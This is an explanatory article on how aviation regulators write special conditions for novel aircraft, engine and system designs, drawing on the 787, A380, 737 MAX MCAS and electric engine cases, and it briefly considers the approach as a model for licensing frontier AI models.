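# Special conditions for novel aircraft designs as a model for certifying frontier AI

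## How aircraft designs are certified and where special conditions fit

In aviation law, a special condition is a binding safety requirement that an authority writes for one particular aircraft, engine or propeller design because its published rules do not adequately cover something new in that design. This problem is common to most technical regulation, because safety rules are based on what engineers learned from earlier products, and manufacturers eventually build something new. Rewriting the rules first can take years, while applying them unchanged may leave an important hazard uncovered. A special condition lets the authority add requirements for the new design without changing its general rules.

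The Boeing 787's wing is a simple example of a design that needed a special condition. Airliners used to have aluminium wings, and the US rule on burst tyres was written for them. It required the access panels on the wing's fuel tanks to resist flying debris but set no requirement for the wing skin around them. The 787's wing is largely carbon-fibre composite, and there was no service record to show how such a skin would behave. According to *Aviation Safety* (2011), a US Government Accountability Office audit of the 787's certification, the regulator specified the size and impact speed of the debris, and Boeing had to show that no such strike would cause a hazardous fuel leak from the tanks.

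### The authorities and their rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States. Its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), dates from 2003 and covered 31 countries by 2022. Each agency publishes airworthiness standards, which are the design and safety rules for a category of product. The standards for large airliners are Part 25 in the US and CS-25 in Europe, and the two use similar numbering.

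Airlines buy aircraft from abroad, so a large manufacturer usually needs approval from both the FAA and EASA. Under a 2008 agreement, which GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022) describes, the manufacturer's home authority takes the lead and the other validates its work. The validating authority still does some scrutiny of its own. When EASA reviewed the 787's composite structure, it relied on the FAA for part of the oversight but also raised review items that the FAA had not, partly because their standards differed.

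### From application to certificate

Before an airliner carries passengers, its maker normally needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the manufacture of copies, and an airworthiness certificate approves each finished aircraft. Special conditions are part of the type certificate. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), sets out the US procedure for obtaining a type certificate.

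The application consists of a form, a three-view drawing of the aircraft and whatever preliminary data the company has. Its date matters more than its contents, because the design must generally meet the standards in force on that day. Later amendments do not apply unless the FAA specifies otherwise or the company chooses to meet them. This spares the company from having to keep up with rule changes during development. To prevent slow projects from using old rules indefinitely, an application for a large airliner expires after five years unless the FAA agrees to a longer period at the outset. A company that misses the deadline can apply again, or it can extend the application and meet the standards in force on a later date, which can be no more than five years before the certificate is issued. Boeing applied for the 787 in March 2003, asked for four extensions and received its certificate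 in August 2011.

The next step is to set the certification basis, the complete list of requirements that this particular design must meet. Most are published standards as they stood on the reference date. Special conditions are on the same list and are equally binding on the applicant. The FAA works through disputed or unfamiliar points in issue papers, and EASA uses certification review items (CRIs) for the same purpose.

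For every requirement on the list, the company and the authority then agree on a means of compliance, which is the test, analysis or inspection that will count as proof. For the 787's structure alone, GAO counted 13 certification plans with 904 deliverables for the FAA to approve. The company and the authority also agree on who checks what, because no authority has the staff to examine everything. Under delegation, the manufacturer's authorised employees make many of the compliance findings on the FAA's behalf. In Europe, the company's approved design organisation makes the findings, and EASA selects some for review according to risk.

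This part of the system came under the most suspicion after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. In a 2022 comparison, GAO found that the FAA's final review covered the completeness of the package and the high-risk areas, but did not usually include an independent look at the technical grounds for each finding. EASA's engineers evaluated those grounds for the findings they reviewed. GAO could not tell whether the difference makes European-certified aircraft any safer.

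Testing follows a fixed order. The applicant first runs its own inspections and tests, and must show that the test article matches the design's drawings, materials and manufacturing processes. Nobody may then change the test article until the FAA has tested it. Official flight tests begin only after the applicant has met the structural requirements and finished the necessary ground tests. At the end, the applicant submits its evidence and a signed statement that it has complied with every applicable requirement.

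If the FAA agrees that the design meets every requirement in its certification basis, the applicant is "entitled" to the certificate, and the FAA has little room to refuse. The one open-ended provision is that the FAA must also find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. If the certification basis omitted a hazard, the FAA would have to rely on that provision at the very end of an expensive programme. Special conditions let the FAA and the company address the hazard earlier, while the company can still change the design.

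The certificate holder must also report listed failures, including engine failures, fires caused by a system fault, and serious structural defects, within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. When the FAA learns of an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design probably share, it issues an airworthiness directive ordering a correction across the fleet. The manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate if it later proposes a change so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from scratch.

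### The wording of 14 CFR 21.16

The US rule on special conditions limits both when the FAA can set them and what they can require. The FAA must first find that its regulations "do not contain adequate or appropriate safety standards" for a product "because of a novel or unusual design feature". It then prescribes whatever standards it judges will bring the product to "a level of safety equivalent to that established in the regulations".

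Existing standards can be inadequate because no rule mentions the new feature. More often, a rule exists but rests on an assumption that the new design breaks, as with the 787's wing skin. The words "or appropriate" cover these cases, in which an applicant could comply with the rule's exact text without addressing the hazard.

The novelty must also be the cause of the gap in the existing rules. Otherwise, an authority could use special conditions to impose its latest ideas on any open application, and the application date would give applicants little protection. Boeing raised this objection to the proposed special conditions for its competitor's A380. It argued that the FAA was imposing a newer rule on emergency exits, one outside the aircraft's certification basis, without a novel feature to justify it. The FAA disagreed, basing its answer on the A380's full upper deck. Whether a feature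 counts as novel can therefore depend on how it is described, since an exit on the upper deck of a double-deck airliner may be novel even though emergency exits in general are not.

Finally, equivalence means that the new requirement should make the unfamiliar design as safe as the rules make familiar ones and, on the face of the text, no safer. This is hard to apply when the rules never stated the level of safety they achieved. US standards, for example, had no crash test for a whole fuselage, because decades of aluminium aircraft had behaved acceptably without one. The FAA therefore set its requirement for the 787's composite fuselage by comparison with earlier airliners of similar size. Boeing had to assess impacts at descent speeds of up to 30 feet per second and show that the 787 would protect the occupants, preserve the space around them and keep the escape paths open about as well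 as those airliners.

### Exemptions and equivalent level of safety findings

People outside the field easily confuse special conditions with two other regulatory tools that adjust a certification basis. EASA's data sheet for the A380 lists all three under separate headings.

An exemption releases an applicant from a rule that is sound and does apply. The applicant petitions for the exemption and argues that it serves the public interest and will not adversely affect safety. For example, Part 25 forbids a door across the route between a passenger seat and an emergency exit, but buyers of airliners fitted out as private aircraft wanted closed bedrooms and offices. The FAA exempted a number of these aircraft, on conditions that included keeping them out of public passenger service.

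An applicant for an equivalent level of safety finding admits that its design departs from the letter of a rule and argues that other factors compensate, rather than asking to be released from the rule. For example, the US standards called for exit signs with the word "EXIT" in red. Some manufacturers preferred the green running figure common elsewhere, and the FAA accepted it through such findings because passengers could recognise the way out just as well.

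The authority initiates a special condition, whereas a manufacturer requests an exemption or an equivalent level of safety finding. The authority does this when the existing standard does not fit the design, and the special condition usually adds a requirement. The FAA also generally publishes a draft for public comment, which GAO cites as one difference from an equivalent level of safety finding.

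In practice, the distinction between special conditions and exemptions is less clear. Some applicants, with both metal and composite aircraft, found it impractical to comply fully with the FAA's rule on lightning and fuel tanks. A 2009 policy allowed the agency to respond with either an exemption or special conditions. For the 787 it chose special conditions, which look much like relief from the rule because they gave Boeing another way to reach the same level of safety. Where a tank feature could not practically meet the normal standard, Boeing had to show that ignition of the tank was "extremely improbable".

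### How unlikely a failure must be

That phrase has a numerical meaning. Aviation authorities sort the possible failures of an aircraft's systems by their consequences, and the worse the consequence, the rarer the failure must be. Rule 25.1309 sets this requirement in both the American and European standards, and the accompanying guidance gives approximate figures for how rare each kind of failure must be.

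| Severity | Effect | Required likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant cut in safety margins or a significant rise in crew workload; possibly injuries | Remote | No more than about 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | A large cut in safety margins, or a crew too overloaded to rely on; serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | No more than about 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
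| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | No more than about 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

In a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a given major failure would happen about 30 times a year at the permitted limits, a given hazardous one about once every three years, and a given catastrophic one about once every 330 years.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from fairly rough estimates. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with perhaps a tenth of those due to aircraft systems. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for all system failures together was one accident per ten million flight hours. The guidance divided that limit equally among an assumed hundred ways an airliner could fail catastrophically, a round number, which left each with a limit of one per billion flight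 hours.

No test programme could fly a billion hours to measure how often a system fails, so engineers calculate this from the failure rates of its components. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in ten billion. This calculation doesn't hold if a shared cause can disable both, so much of the work is showing that the channels are independent. The authorities also generally don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however small its calculated probability.

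### The Airbus A380

A new airliner has few special conditions compared with the number of ordinary rules it must meet. GAO counted 15 for the 787. FlightGlobal's *Regulators impose requirements aimed at ensuring double-deck giant's crashworthiness matches existing airliners*, published while the A380 was still being certified, reported ten proposed special conditions, most of them due to the aircraft's two full-length decks. One was a crash-survival requirement like the 787's. For this requirement, the FAA wanted a new measure, the "limit of reasonable survivability", to compare the A380 with existing airliners. Airbus called the proposals routine.

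A special condition stays with the design. The FAA noted that the A380's conditions would also apply to any model with the same unusual feature that Airbus later added to the certificate. The FAA can also add conditions after certification. Long after the A380 entered service, it issued another for a wired and wireless network that allowed access to the aircraft's electronics from inside the aircraft. But Part 25 has hundreds of sections, and even for an airliner as unusual as the A380, the special conditions supplemented existing rules that mostly still worked.

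### The interest from AI policy

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, have no general standards like Part 25, and each generation can bring abilities that no existing rule covers. Special conditions are appealing here because they let a regulator write binding requirements for one new product at a time. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes licensing frontier models on the pattern of FAA type certification, with the regulator and developer drawing up a certification basis for each model during its training. Without general standards to draw on, nearly every requirement in that basis would be the equivalent of a special condition.

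For this to work, someone would have to recognise the novel feature before it did harm, but some of a model's abilities are discovered only after training or in public use. The regulator would need an accepted level of safety that the new requirement must match. It would also need tests whose results hold outside the laboratory, and the power to keep a model off the market until the developer has passed them. The main obstacles that *Certified Safe* lists for its scheme include producing a sufficiently complete list of requirements and finding experiments that can reliably demonstrate that each one is met.

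## How a novel design feature is identified

Before the FAA can write a special condition, someone has to notice that a design feature is "novel or unusual". Under the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), its internal order on recording certification questions, staff compare the feature with the airworthiness standards that apply to the project. They judge it against "the state of technology foreseen when the applicable regulations were codified", not by whether it is new to the world.

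An old technology can count as novel. Lithium-ion batteries were common in laptops when the FAA opened issue paper SE-9 on those in the 787, but the agency had written its battery rule with older types in mind. A new technology, on the other hand, may not need a special condition if the existing standards cover its hazards. The FAA and the applicant may then only need to agree on a new means of compliance. For example, a new kind of sensor might still have to meet the existing limits on how often a system can fail.

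Whether a feature counts as novel also depends on the date of the rules. Once the FAA amends a standard to cover a feature, the feature is no longer novel for later applicants, but an earlier applicant with the same feature may still need a special condition.

If engineers come to understand an old hazard better, the FAA can open an issue paper and ask for a new means of compliance, but it cannot issue a special condition on that basis alone.

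EASA can write special conditions on wider grounds. Point 21.B.75 of Europe's Part 21 covers features that are novel compared with the design practices behind EASA's standards, aircraft whose intended use is unconventional, and cases where a newly identified hazard or experience with similar products in service has shown that an unsafe condition may develop. In each case the existing standards must be inadequate for that reason, and the aim is still an equivalent level of safety.

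The difference matters most for an ordinary design with a hazard that engineers discover late. EASA can add a requirement to an application already under way. The FAA would have to amend its general rules or rely on its power to refuse to certify an aircraft with an unsafe feature. The application date therefore gives European applicants less protection against new requirements.

### Who raises the question, and when

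The applicant is usually the first to judge what is new, because it knows the design best. The formal application contains little detail, but nearly all applicants also submit a certification plan, according to the FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposed rule that would make such plans compulsory. In the plan, the applicant proposes a certification basis, including any special conditions it expects to need.

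FAA engineers can add to that list after briefings, design reviews and inspections of hardware. The project manager, the technical specialists and the staff responsible for the standards can all propose an issue paper at any time before the FAA issues the certificate. At the start of a project, the FAA prioritises identifying issues over resolving them, and it accepts that staff often discover significant design features only later. It introduced issue papers because staff had handled problems in conversations and letters, and many unresolved problems had come to light only near the end of a programme.

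Staff do not open an issue paper for routine matters, and they may treat a matter as routine for an experienced manufacturer but significant for a newcomer. This saves effort, but a large, familiar company may then face fewer questions about a feature it describes as ordinary.

### FAA issue papers

An issue paper has four stages:

1. The FAA's project manager or a specialist writes a short statement of the issue and the background to it.
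2. The FAA adds its position.
3. The applicant adds its own position, and the two sides discuss and revise the paper.
4. The FAA writes the conclusion.

When an applicant asks for an equivalent level of safety finding, or proposes a means of compliance outside written policy, it states its position before the FAA does. The FAA tries to reach agreement, but its managers can decide the matter if the two sides can't agree. The approved conclusion then becomes the FAA's requirement, and the applicant can reopen the question only with new information or a new proposal.

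The project manager works in a local certification office. The 2014 order gives the final say to a directorate, the part of the FAA then responsible for a whole category of aircraft. Its specialists and managers initial the paper, and its representative signs the last page. They must do this for each stage of the paper that the FAA releases to the applicant, partly so that they can compare it with similar papers from other projects. Otherwise, two local offices could give manufacturers different answers to the same question.

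Issue papers cover much more than special conditions. The main types are:

| Type | What the paper settles |
|---|---|
| G-1 | The certification basis, including special conditions and the reasons for choosing each edition of the rules |
| G-2 | The compliance checklist, which pairs each requirement with a means of compliance |
| G-3 | The environmental rules, such as noise limits |
| G-4 | The importing country's requirements and who checks them |
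| Means of compliance | How to show compliance when the design is peculiar in some way; this is the most common type |
| Equivalent level of safety | Whether other factors make up for a departure from the letter of a rule |
| Proposed special condition | Why the existing standards fall short, and the wording of the new requirement |
| Unsafe feature | The correction of a feature that could prevent certification |

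The FAA drafts a special condition based on the wording in the closed paper and publishes the draft for comment. It does this even if the applicant already meets the requirement voluntarily, so that the certification basis remains an exact record of what the design had to satisfy.

Makers of electric air taxis and other new kinds of aircraft have complained that certification is slow and opaque. Agreeing on the G-1 paper takes up much of the time, according to *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). A bill before the US Congress would require the FAA to publish a stable policy on subjects that issue papers commonly address, along with expected times for each step. A Senate committee approved it in July 2026 after amending it to make the times non-binding. A stable policy could let specialists concentrate on features that really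 are new. Under the 2014 order, if staff reuse an issue paper across many projects, that is already a sign that the FAA should turn it into general guidance.

### EASA's certification review items

EASA's CRIs are structured much like issue papers, with a statement of the issue, the positions of EASA and the applicant, and a conclusion. CRI A-01 records the certification basis, as the FAA's G-1 paper does. Others cover special conditions, equivalent safety findings and unfamiliar means of compliance. An EASA project certification manager runs the project, and specialists in each discipline work out the agency's technical position.

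In Europe, novelty also affects how much of the compliance work EASA checks. Under point 21.B.100 of Part 21, the agency decides which demonstrations of compliance to review based on how novel, complex and safety-critical a part of the project is, and how well the design organisation has performed. If EASA wrongly regards a feature as routine, it can therefore fail to set a new requirement and also fail to examine the feature closely.

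### What the public can see

The procedures are public, set out in the order and in the FAA's *Issue Paper Process* (2014), a guide for applicants. But the FAA withholds open issue papers as internal deliberation, as far as freedom-of-information law allows. It may release a closed one on request, after consulting the applicant about removing proprietary information. It publishes special conditions in draft and final form, and posts a memorandum explaining each equivalent level of safety finding in an online database. EASA also publishes special conditions but generally keeps the full CRIs confidential.

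Outsiders can thus read about features that the authorities judged novel, but they seldom learn which features the authorities judged routine or never considered. They usually find out only after an accident. For example, the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, a web page of documents released after that aircraft's two crashes, includes material on the flight-control function that investigators linked to the crashes.

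### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the handling would meet the FAA's standards. Without a command from the pilots, MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It used data from a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

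The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017. In October 2018 one flown by Lion Air crashed about twelve minutes after take-off from Jakarta, and in March 2019 one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Investigators found that wrong data from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, while the pilots also faced misleading instruments and a persistent stall warning.

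According to a later FAA account, Boeing first intended MCAS to work only at high altitude and to move the stabiliser by up to 0.55 degrees. During development, Boeing extended it to relatively low altitudes and speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The official investigations generally found that Boeing had not adequately disclosed these changes to the FAA. They also found that Boeing's safety assessments considered a single activation of MCAS but not repeated ones.

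Boeing had also presented MCAS as something familiar. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020), in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft*, reported that Boeing told the FAA that MCAS modified an existing function, called speed trim, and had limited range and use. According to *The Design, Development, & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might increase the certification and training work. Boeing decided to describe it externally as an addition to speed trim, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

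The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) was the most detailed examination of the certification. The FAA set up the review panel in June 2019 with members from NASA, the FAA and aviation authorities in Europe, China, Brazil and elsewhere. The panel found that the FAA knew about MCAS, but Boeing had given the information in fragments to separate groups, so nobody at the agency could easily see what the whole function did.

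The panel concluded that MCAS was novel for certification purposes. Pilots and autopilots normally use the stabiliser to trim an aircraft, or balance it so that the pilot need not keep pushing or pulling on the controls. MCAS used it to change how heavy the controls felt. The rules were not written with this use in mind, and the panel said that it should have led to an issue paper. The panel believed that FAA staff would probably have required one if they had fully understood MCAS, and that preparing it would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose.

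That is a judgement made in hindsight, and an issue paper might not have led to a special condition. Existing rules already covered much of the danger. According to the investigations, Boeing should have classed a failure of MCAS as potentially catastrophic, and the general ban on catastrophic single failures would then have applied to its reliance on one sensor. But an issue paper would have made FAA specialists examine MCAS as a whole, including whether Boeing had classified its failures correctly.

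### How delegation reduced scrutiny

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing through an organization designation authorization (ODA). The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA was too little involved, and knew too little about MCAS, to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was sufficient. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) noted that the panel also heard of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who held delegated authority. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel judged that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the project.

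Delegation and disclosure affect each other. The FAA decides what to delegate partly based on how new and dangerous a feature appears. If the applicant describes the feature as a small extension of something familiar, the FAA is more likely to leave the review to the applicant's staff. If the design later changes, those staff may be the only reviewers who know, and the FAA has no obvious reason to take the review back.

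Boeing also holds a separate delegation to certify that finished aircraft are ready for delivery. In July 2026 the FAA allowed the company to resume certifying all its own 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as airworthy, according to *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (Funk, 2026). Regulators had taken over that job for the 737 MAX in 2019. The decision does not affect who judges a new design.

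The panel made 12 recommendations. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) highlighted the panel's call for more attention to how pilots cope with increasing automation. The panel also wanted employees with delegated authority to be able to speak directly to FAA engineers without fear of punishment, and it made a recommendation about how the FAA handles new versions of old aircraft.

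### New versions of old designs

For the 737 MAX, Boeing amended the type certificate of the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of applying for a new one. Under 14 CFR 21.101, the changed product rule, a changed aircraft must generally meet the standards in force when the company applies for the change. But if the change is not "significant", the company can use older standards. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

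Older standards can still apply after a significant change, in areas the change does not affect. They can also apply where meeting the newer standards would be impractical or add little to safety. For the 737 MAX, the FAA accepted that fully meeting the latest rule on crew alerts was impractical.

The rule spares manufacturers from redesigning parts that have worked well for decades. It also focuses the review on what has changed, and a function like MCAS can look minor on a list of changes even though it affects the pilots, the sensors and the tail together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed the process, which worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, the integration of systems, or human factors. The panel recommended that the FAA assess every change in the context of the whole aircraft. It also wanted criteria for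 deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety improvements.

The US Congress ordered a review of the rule in 2020, and the FAA later set up an advisory committee. In July 2026, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommended comparing the changed aircraft with a "reference type design" when deciding whether it needs a new type certificate. This would make it harder for a manufacturer to turn an old design into a very different one through a series of modest changes, though how much harder would depend on which earlier version served as the reference. The committee also wanted applicants to check repeatedly for other parts of the aircraft affected by a change, instead of listing them only once.

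Defining a significant change has proved difficult. A working group of international authorities criticised one of the committee's earlier definitions as complex and imprecise, and warned that it could change the number of alterations that count as significant, perhaps reducing it. The committee then simplified the definition. Its proposals are still recommendations, and the rule continues to affect new aircraft. The FAA certified the MAX 10, the latest version of the 737 MAX, in October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

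### The 2020 law and the disclosure rule

Congress ordered that review in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020. Section 105 instructs the FAA to require companies to disclose safety-critical information about large airliners. It also instructs the FAA to set milestones during certification at which the agency and the company would have to reassess each system and consider whether changes during development had made it novel or unusual. MCAS is the obvious example, because it became much more powerful after Boeing first described it.

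The FAA proposed a rule to carry out section 105 in January 2024. Applicants for new or amended type certificates would have to disclose five kinds of information:

- how any system that can control the aircraft or alter its flight path without a command from the crew works, and how it can fail;
- the same details for the autopilot and automatic throttle, including how they show the crew what they are doing;
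- failures or operating conditions that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results;
- any handling quality that would break the rules without software to correct it;
- safety assessments of these control systems and of any other system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

An applicant would have to submit the information within a year of applying or at least six months before its requested certification date, whichever came first. It would then have three business days to report any discovery or design change that materially altered what it had submitted. The information would go directly to the FAA, not to company employees acting on the FAA's behalf. Companies that already hold certificates would have 90 days to submit anything they knew but had not disclosed, and would then have to report new discoveries.

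MCAS would have fallen under at least two of the five headings, because it acted without the pilots' command and corrected handling that would otherwise have broken the rules. The FAA names MCAS as an example of such corrective software. The increase in its power would probably also have triggered the three-day deadline. One weakness of the rule would be that the heading on dangerous failures depends on what the company itself expects or has concluded, and the investigations faulted Boeing's judgement on that point.

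The FAA expected the rule to cost companies little because it mostly requires what they already do. This suggests its main effect would be to make existing practice enforceable and to stop important facts from staying with a company's delegated staff.

The FAA extended the comment period for the proposed rule in March 2024 (FR Tracker, *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information; Extension of Comment Period*, 2024) but had not adopted the rule by September 2026. The eCFR text of Part 21 in force in June 2026 contained none of the proposed disclosure paragraphs, and the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, updated on 15 September 2026, listed no final version.

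## How a special condition is written and adopted

After the FAA and the applicant close the issue paper on a novel feature, the FAA turns its conclusion into a rule. The rule binds only one company, but the FAA adopts it publicly, through much the same steps as a general regulation. For example, the FAA has written similar special conditions for several manufacturers of electric aircraft engines since 2020, and its published replies to comments show how it chose the wording.

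### Notice and comment in the United States

US administrative law does not require public notice for a rule that applies to a single company, but the FAA's own regulations, in 14 CFR 11.38, commit it to publishing proposed special conditions for comment. The notice appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and official notices. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), a typical notice about an electric engine made by ZeroAvia, describes the engine, names the novel feature, explains why the existing standards do not fit, and goes through the proposed requirements one by one.

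Anyone can comment on the proposal, including competitors and foreign authorities. The ZeroAvia notice allowed 32 days for this. The FAA posts the comments online, except for confidential business information, along with a summary of any substantive conversation about the proposal. But by this stage, the FAA and the applicant have negotiated the main points in private through the issue paper.

The FAA then publishes the final special conditions with its replies to the comments. The conditions become part of the certification basis under 14 CFR 21.17 and, as with the A380, extend to later models with the same feature. In January 2025, for example, the French company Safran asked to add two models to its pending application for an electric engine. A year later, the FAA extended the engine's special conditions to the whole series in an amendment that left the requirements substantively unchanged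 (FAA, 2026).

### Final text first: the Boeing 757

Under 14 CFR 11.38, the FAA can issue the final text before taking comments if waiting would significantly delay the delivery of aircraft, or if the public has already had a chance to comment on nearly identical conditions and the FAA thinks new comments are unlikely.

The FAA relied on the second reason in the Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2026) for a modified Boeing 757-200. Honeywell had applied in March 2025 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing design. It wanted to install a digital system that would connect the aircraft's previously isolated electronics to outside networks, including the internet and satellite services. This connection could let an intruder or a computer virus reach systems the aircraft needs for safe flight. The FAA had published the same requirements for comment several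 times and received no substantive comments. It therefore made the conditions effective on 1 June 2026 and accepted comments until 16 July.

Honeywell has to meet three requirements:

- protect the aircraft's electronic systems from unauthorised outside access, including access that maintenance work might make possible;
- identify and assess the security threats, and put effective protection in place;
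- give the airline procedures for keeping that protection working, including after later modifications.

The conditions do not specify a particular attack, test or security standard. This makes them easy to reuse on other aircraft, because design-specific details can go into the means of compliance. The feature still counts as novel under the FAA's test, even when the same conditions have been applied to earlier aircraft.

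The FAA said it might change the conditions in response to comments, but a late comment probably has less influence than an early one because Honeywell already has to comply with the published text.

### EASA's consultation

EASA also consults the public, under a procedure its management board adopted in 2007. It publishes important special conditions for at least three weeks of comment, unless it has already agreed and published the same text. The FAA has a similar exception but still invites comments afterwards.

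EASA and the FAA differ more in how broadly their special conditions apply. EASA has written some for a kind of technology instead of a single company's product. SC E-18 covers electric propulsion units for small aeroplanes, and SC E-19 covers electric and hybrid propulsion systems. A European applicant can therefore read many of its likely requirements before it finishes designing its engine, whereas an American applicant has to infer them from the conditions the FAA set for a competitor. But a special condition meant for many applicants is close to being a general standard.

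### Fitting electric engines into Part 33

According to Warwick's *FAA Issues Special Conditions For Electric Engine Certification*, magniX was the first company to apply for FAA certification of an electric propulsion unit. It applied in April 2019 for two engines, now called the magni350 and magni650. The FAA proposed the first special conditions for such engines in November 2020 (*Special Conditions*, 2020) and issued the final version in September 2021.

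The airworthiness standards for engines, Part 33, date from the mid-1960s and were written for engines that burn fuel. Most of Part 33 applies only to piston engines, turbine engines or both, and an electric engine is neither. On a literal reading, magniX, which makes electric engines, could have ignored even the rules on fire and materials. The first condition in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2021) for magniX therefore applies the few sections that cover every kind of engine. The other 31 conditions keep, adapt or replace the existing rules on the remaining subjects.

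The FAA kept the rules whose purpose does not depend on the source of power. The conditions on materials, engine mounts and accessory attachments are each a single sentence that applies the existing section of Part 33.

The FAA kept the basic rule that an engine must have the cooling it needs. An electric engine that loses cooling can overheat quickly and fail abruptly, so if the engine's safety analysis relies on cooling, magniX must also document how to monitor the cooling system. After comments from Rolls-Royce and Canada's aviation authority, the FAA required instruments that let the crew monitor the system, unless magniX can show they are unnecessary. The FAA also added blocked cooling to the list of hazardous engine effects.

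Existing rules covered fire but not all the ways a high-voltage system could cause harm. The FAA kept the fire rule and required magniX to protect its high-voltage wiring against arc faults, which are powerful discharges between conductors that can destroy a wire's insulation and start a fire. For any wiring left unprotected, magniX had to show by analysis that a fault would not be hazardous. The FAA also added electrocution, whether of maintenance workers or people on board, to the list of hazardous effects.

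The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for an engine by the American manufacturer BETA Technologies added a separate condition for electrical systems. It requires, among other things, that the engine be able to isolate a faulty power source and that no single electrical failure have a hazardous effect.

**Endurance.** The turbine rule prescribes a test of at least 150 hours with a set schedule of power settings. The FAA decided this was a poor test of electronic components, which heat up and wear out differently. An electric engine must instead run through increases and decreases in power and hold each setting long enough to produce the extreme physical conditions at its limits. The special conditions do not specify how many hours this takes. The company proposes a test, and the FAA decides whether it is acceptable.

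The inspection after the test also had to change. Mechanics can completely dismantle a piston or turbine engine to look for damage, but they cannot take some electrical components apart without destroying them. For those components, the manufacturer has to use the test results to set intervals for inspection or replacement.

The new endurance rule could suit many different designs, but it leaves the severity of the test to a later agreement between the company and the FAA. The public can therefore comment on the need for an endurance test without ever seeing how severe it will be.

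### Deciding what is equivalent

To judge equivalent safety, the FAA took the rules in Part 33 one at a time, asked what harm each was meant to prevent, and considered whether an electric engine could cause the same harm in another way. Its published reasoning does not give an overall figure for Part 33 that an electric engine has to match.

The rule on power response, for example, requires a fuel-burning engine to be able to gain power quickly without damaging itself. If its control system supplies the wrong mixture of fuel and air, the engine can surge, stall or exceed its limits. An electric engine has no such mixture, but it can respond too slowly to provide enough thrust, or put too much torque (twisting force) on the shaft and propeller. The FAA therefore kept the requirement for a safe increase in power and added one on torque at the suggestion of the aircraft manufacturer Textron.

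The FAA took a similar approach to birds and ice. The turbine rules specify what an engine must withstand because a turbine takes in large amounts of air for combustion. The magniX engines take in air mainly for cooling, so the FAA required only that objects likely to enter the engine not cause a hazardous effect or an unacceptable loss of power. Textron asked for specific numbers and sizes of birds, but the FAA refused.

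Sometimes a rule doesn't fit a new engine mainly because of what it assumes about the aircraft. Under the turbine rule, a complete loss of power counts as a minor engine effect if nothing else goes wrong. This is reasonable for an airliner that can keep flying on its other engine, but BETA's engine was initially meant for a single-engine aeroplane. The FAA cited experience showing that a loss of power can be more dangerous in such aircraft, so it did not carry over the assumption.

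This method works less well when people disagree about which old rule is the right comparison. Part 33 has strict requirements for failures in an engine's electronic controls, which are usually the only major electrical system in a fuel-burning engine. In an electric engine, the parts that produce the power are electrical too. Rolls-Royce worried in 2021 that the FAA would apply the control-system rules to these parts, and the BETA conditions later explicitly applied them.

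The General Aviation Manufacturers Association objected that the motor's wire windings do the job of mechanical parts, which have never had to meet such requirements. The FAA replied that it was applying the existing criteria for electrical systems to all the electrical systems in the engine. Both positions are consistent with the aim of equivalent safety, because the requirement is stricter than the one for parts that do the same job but the same as the one for parts that can fail in the same way.

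Writing a condition is also difficult when the hazard has no clear counterpart in the old rules. The FAA required magniX to show that its engines could operate at their temperature limits with some margin. EASA wanted to remove this condition because neither agency's engine standards contained it and because an engine that came through the endurance test in good condition had already shown enough margin. The FAA kept it because excessive temperature is directly related to one of the main ways these engines fail. To make the whole engine as safe as a conventional one, the FAA may have to add a test that conventional engines never needed.

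### The dispute over failure rates

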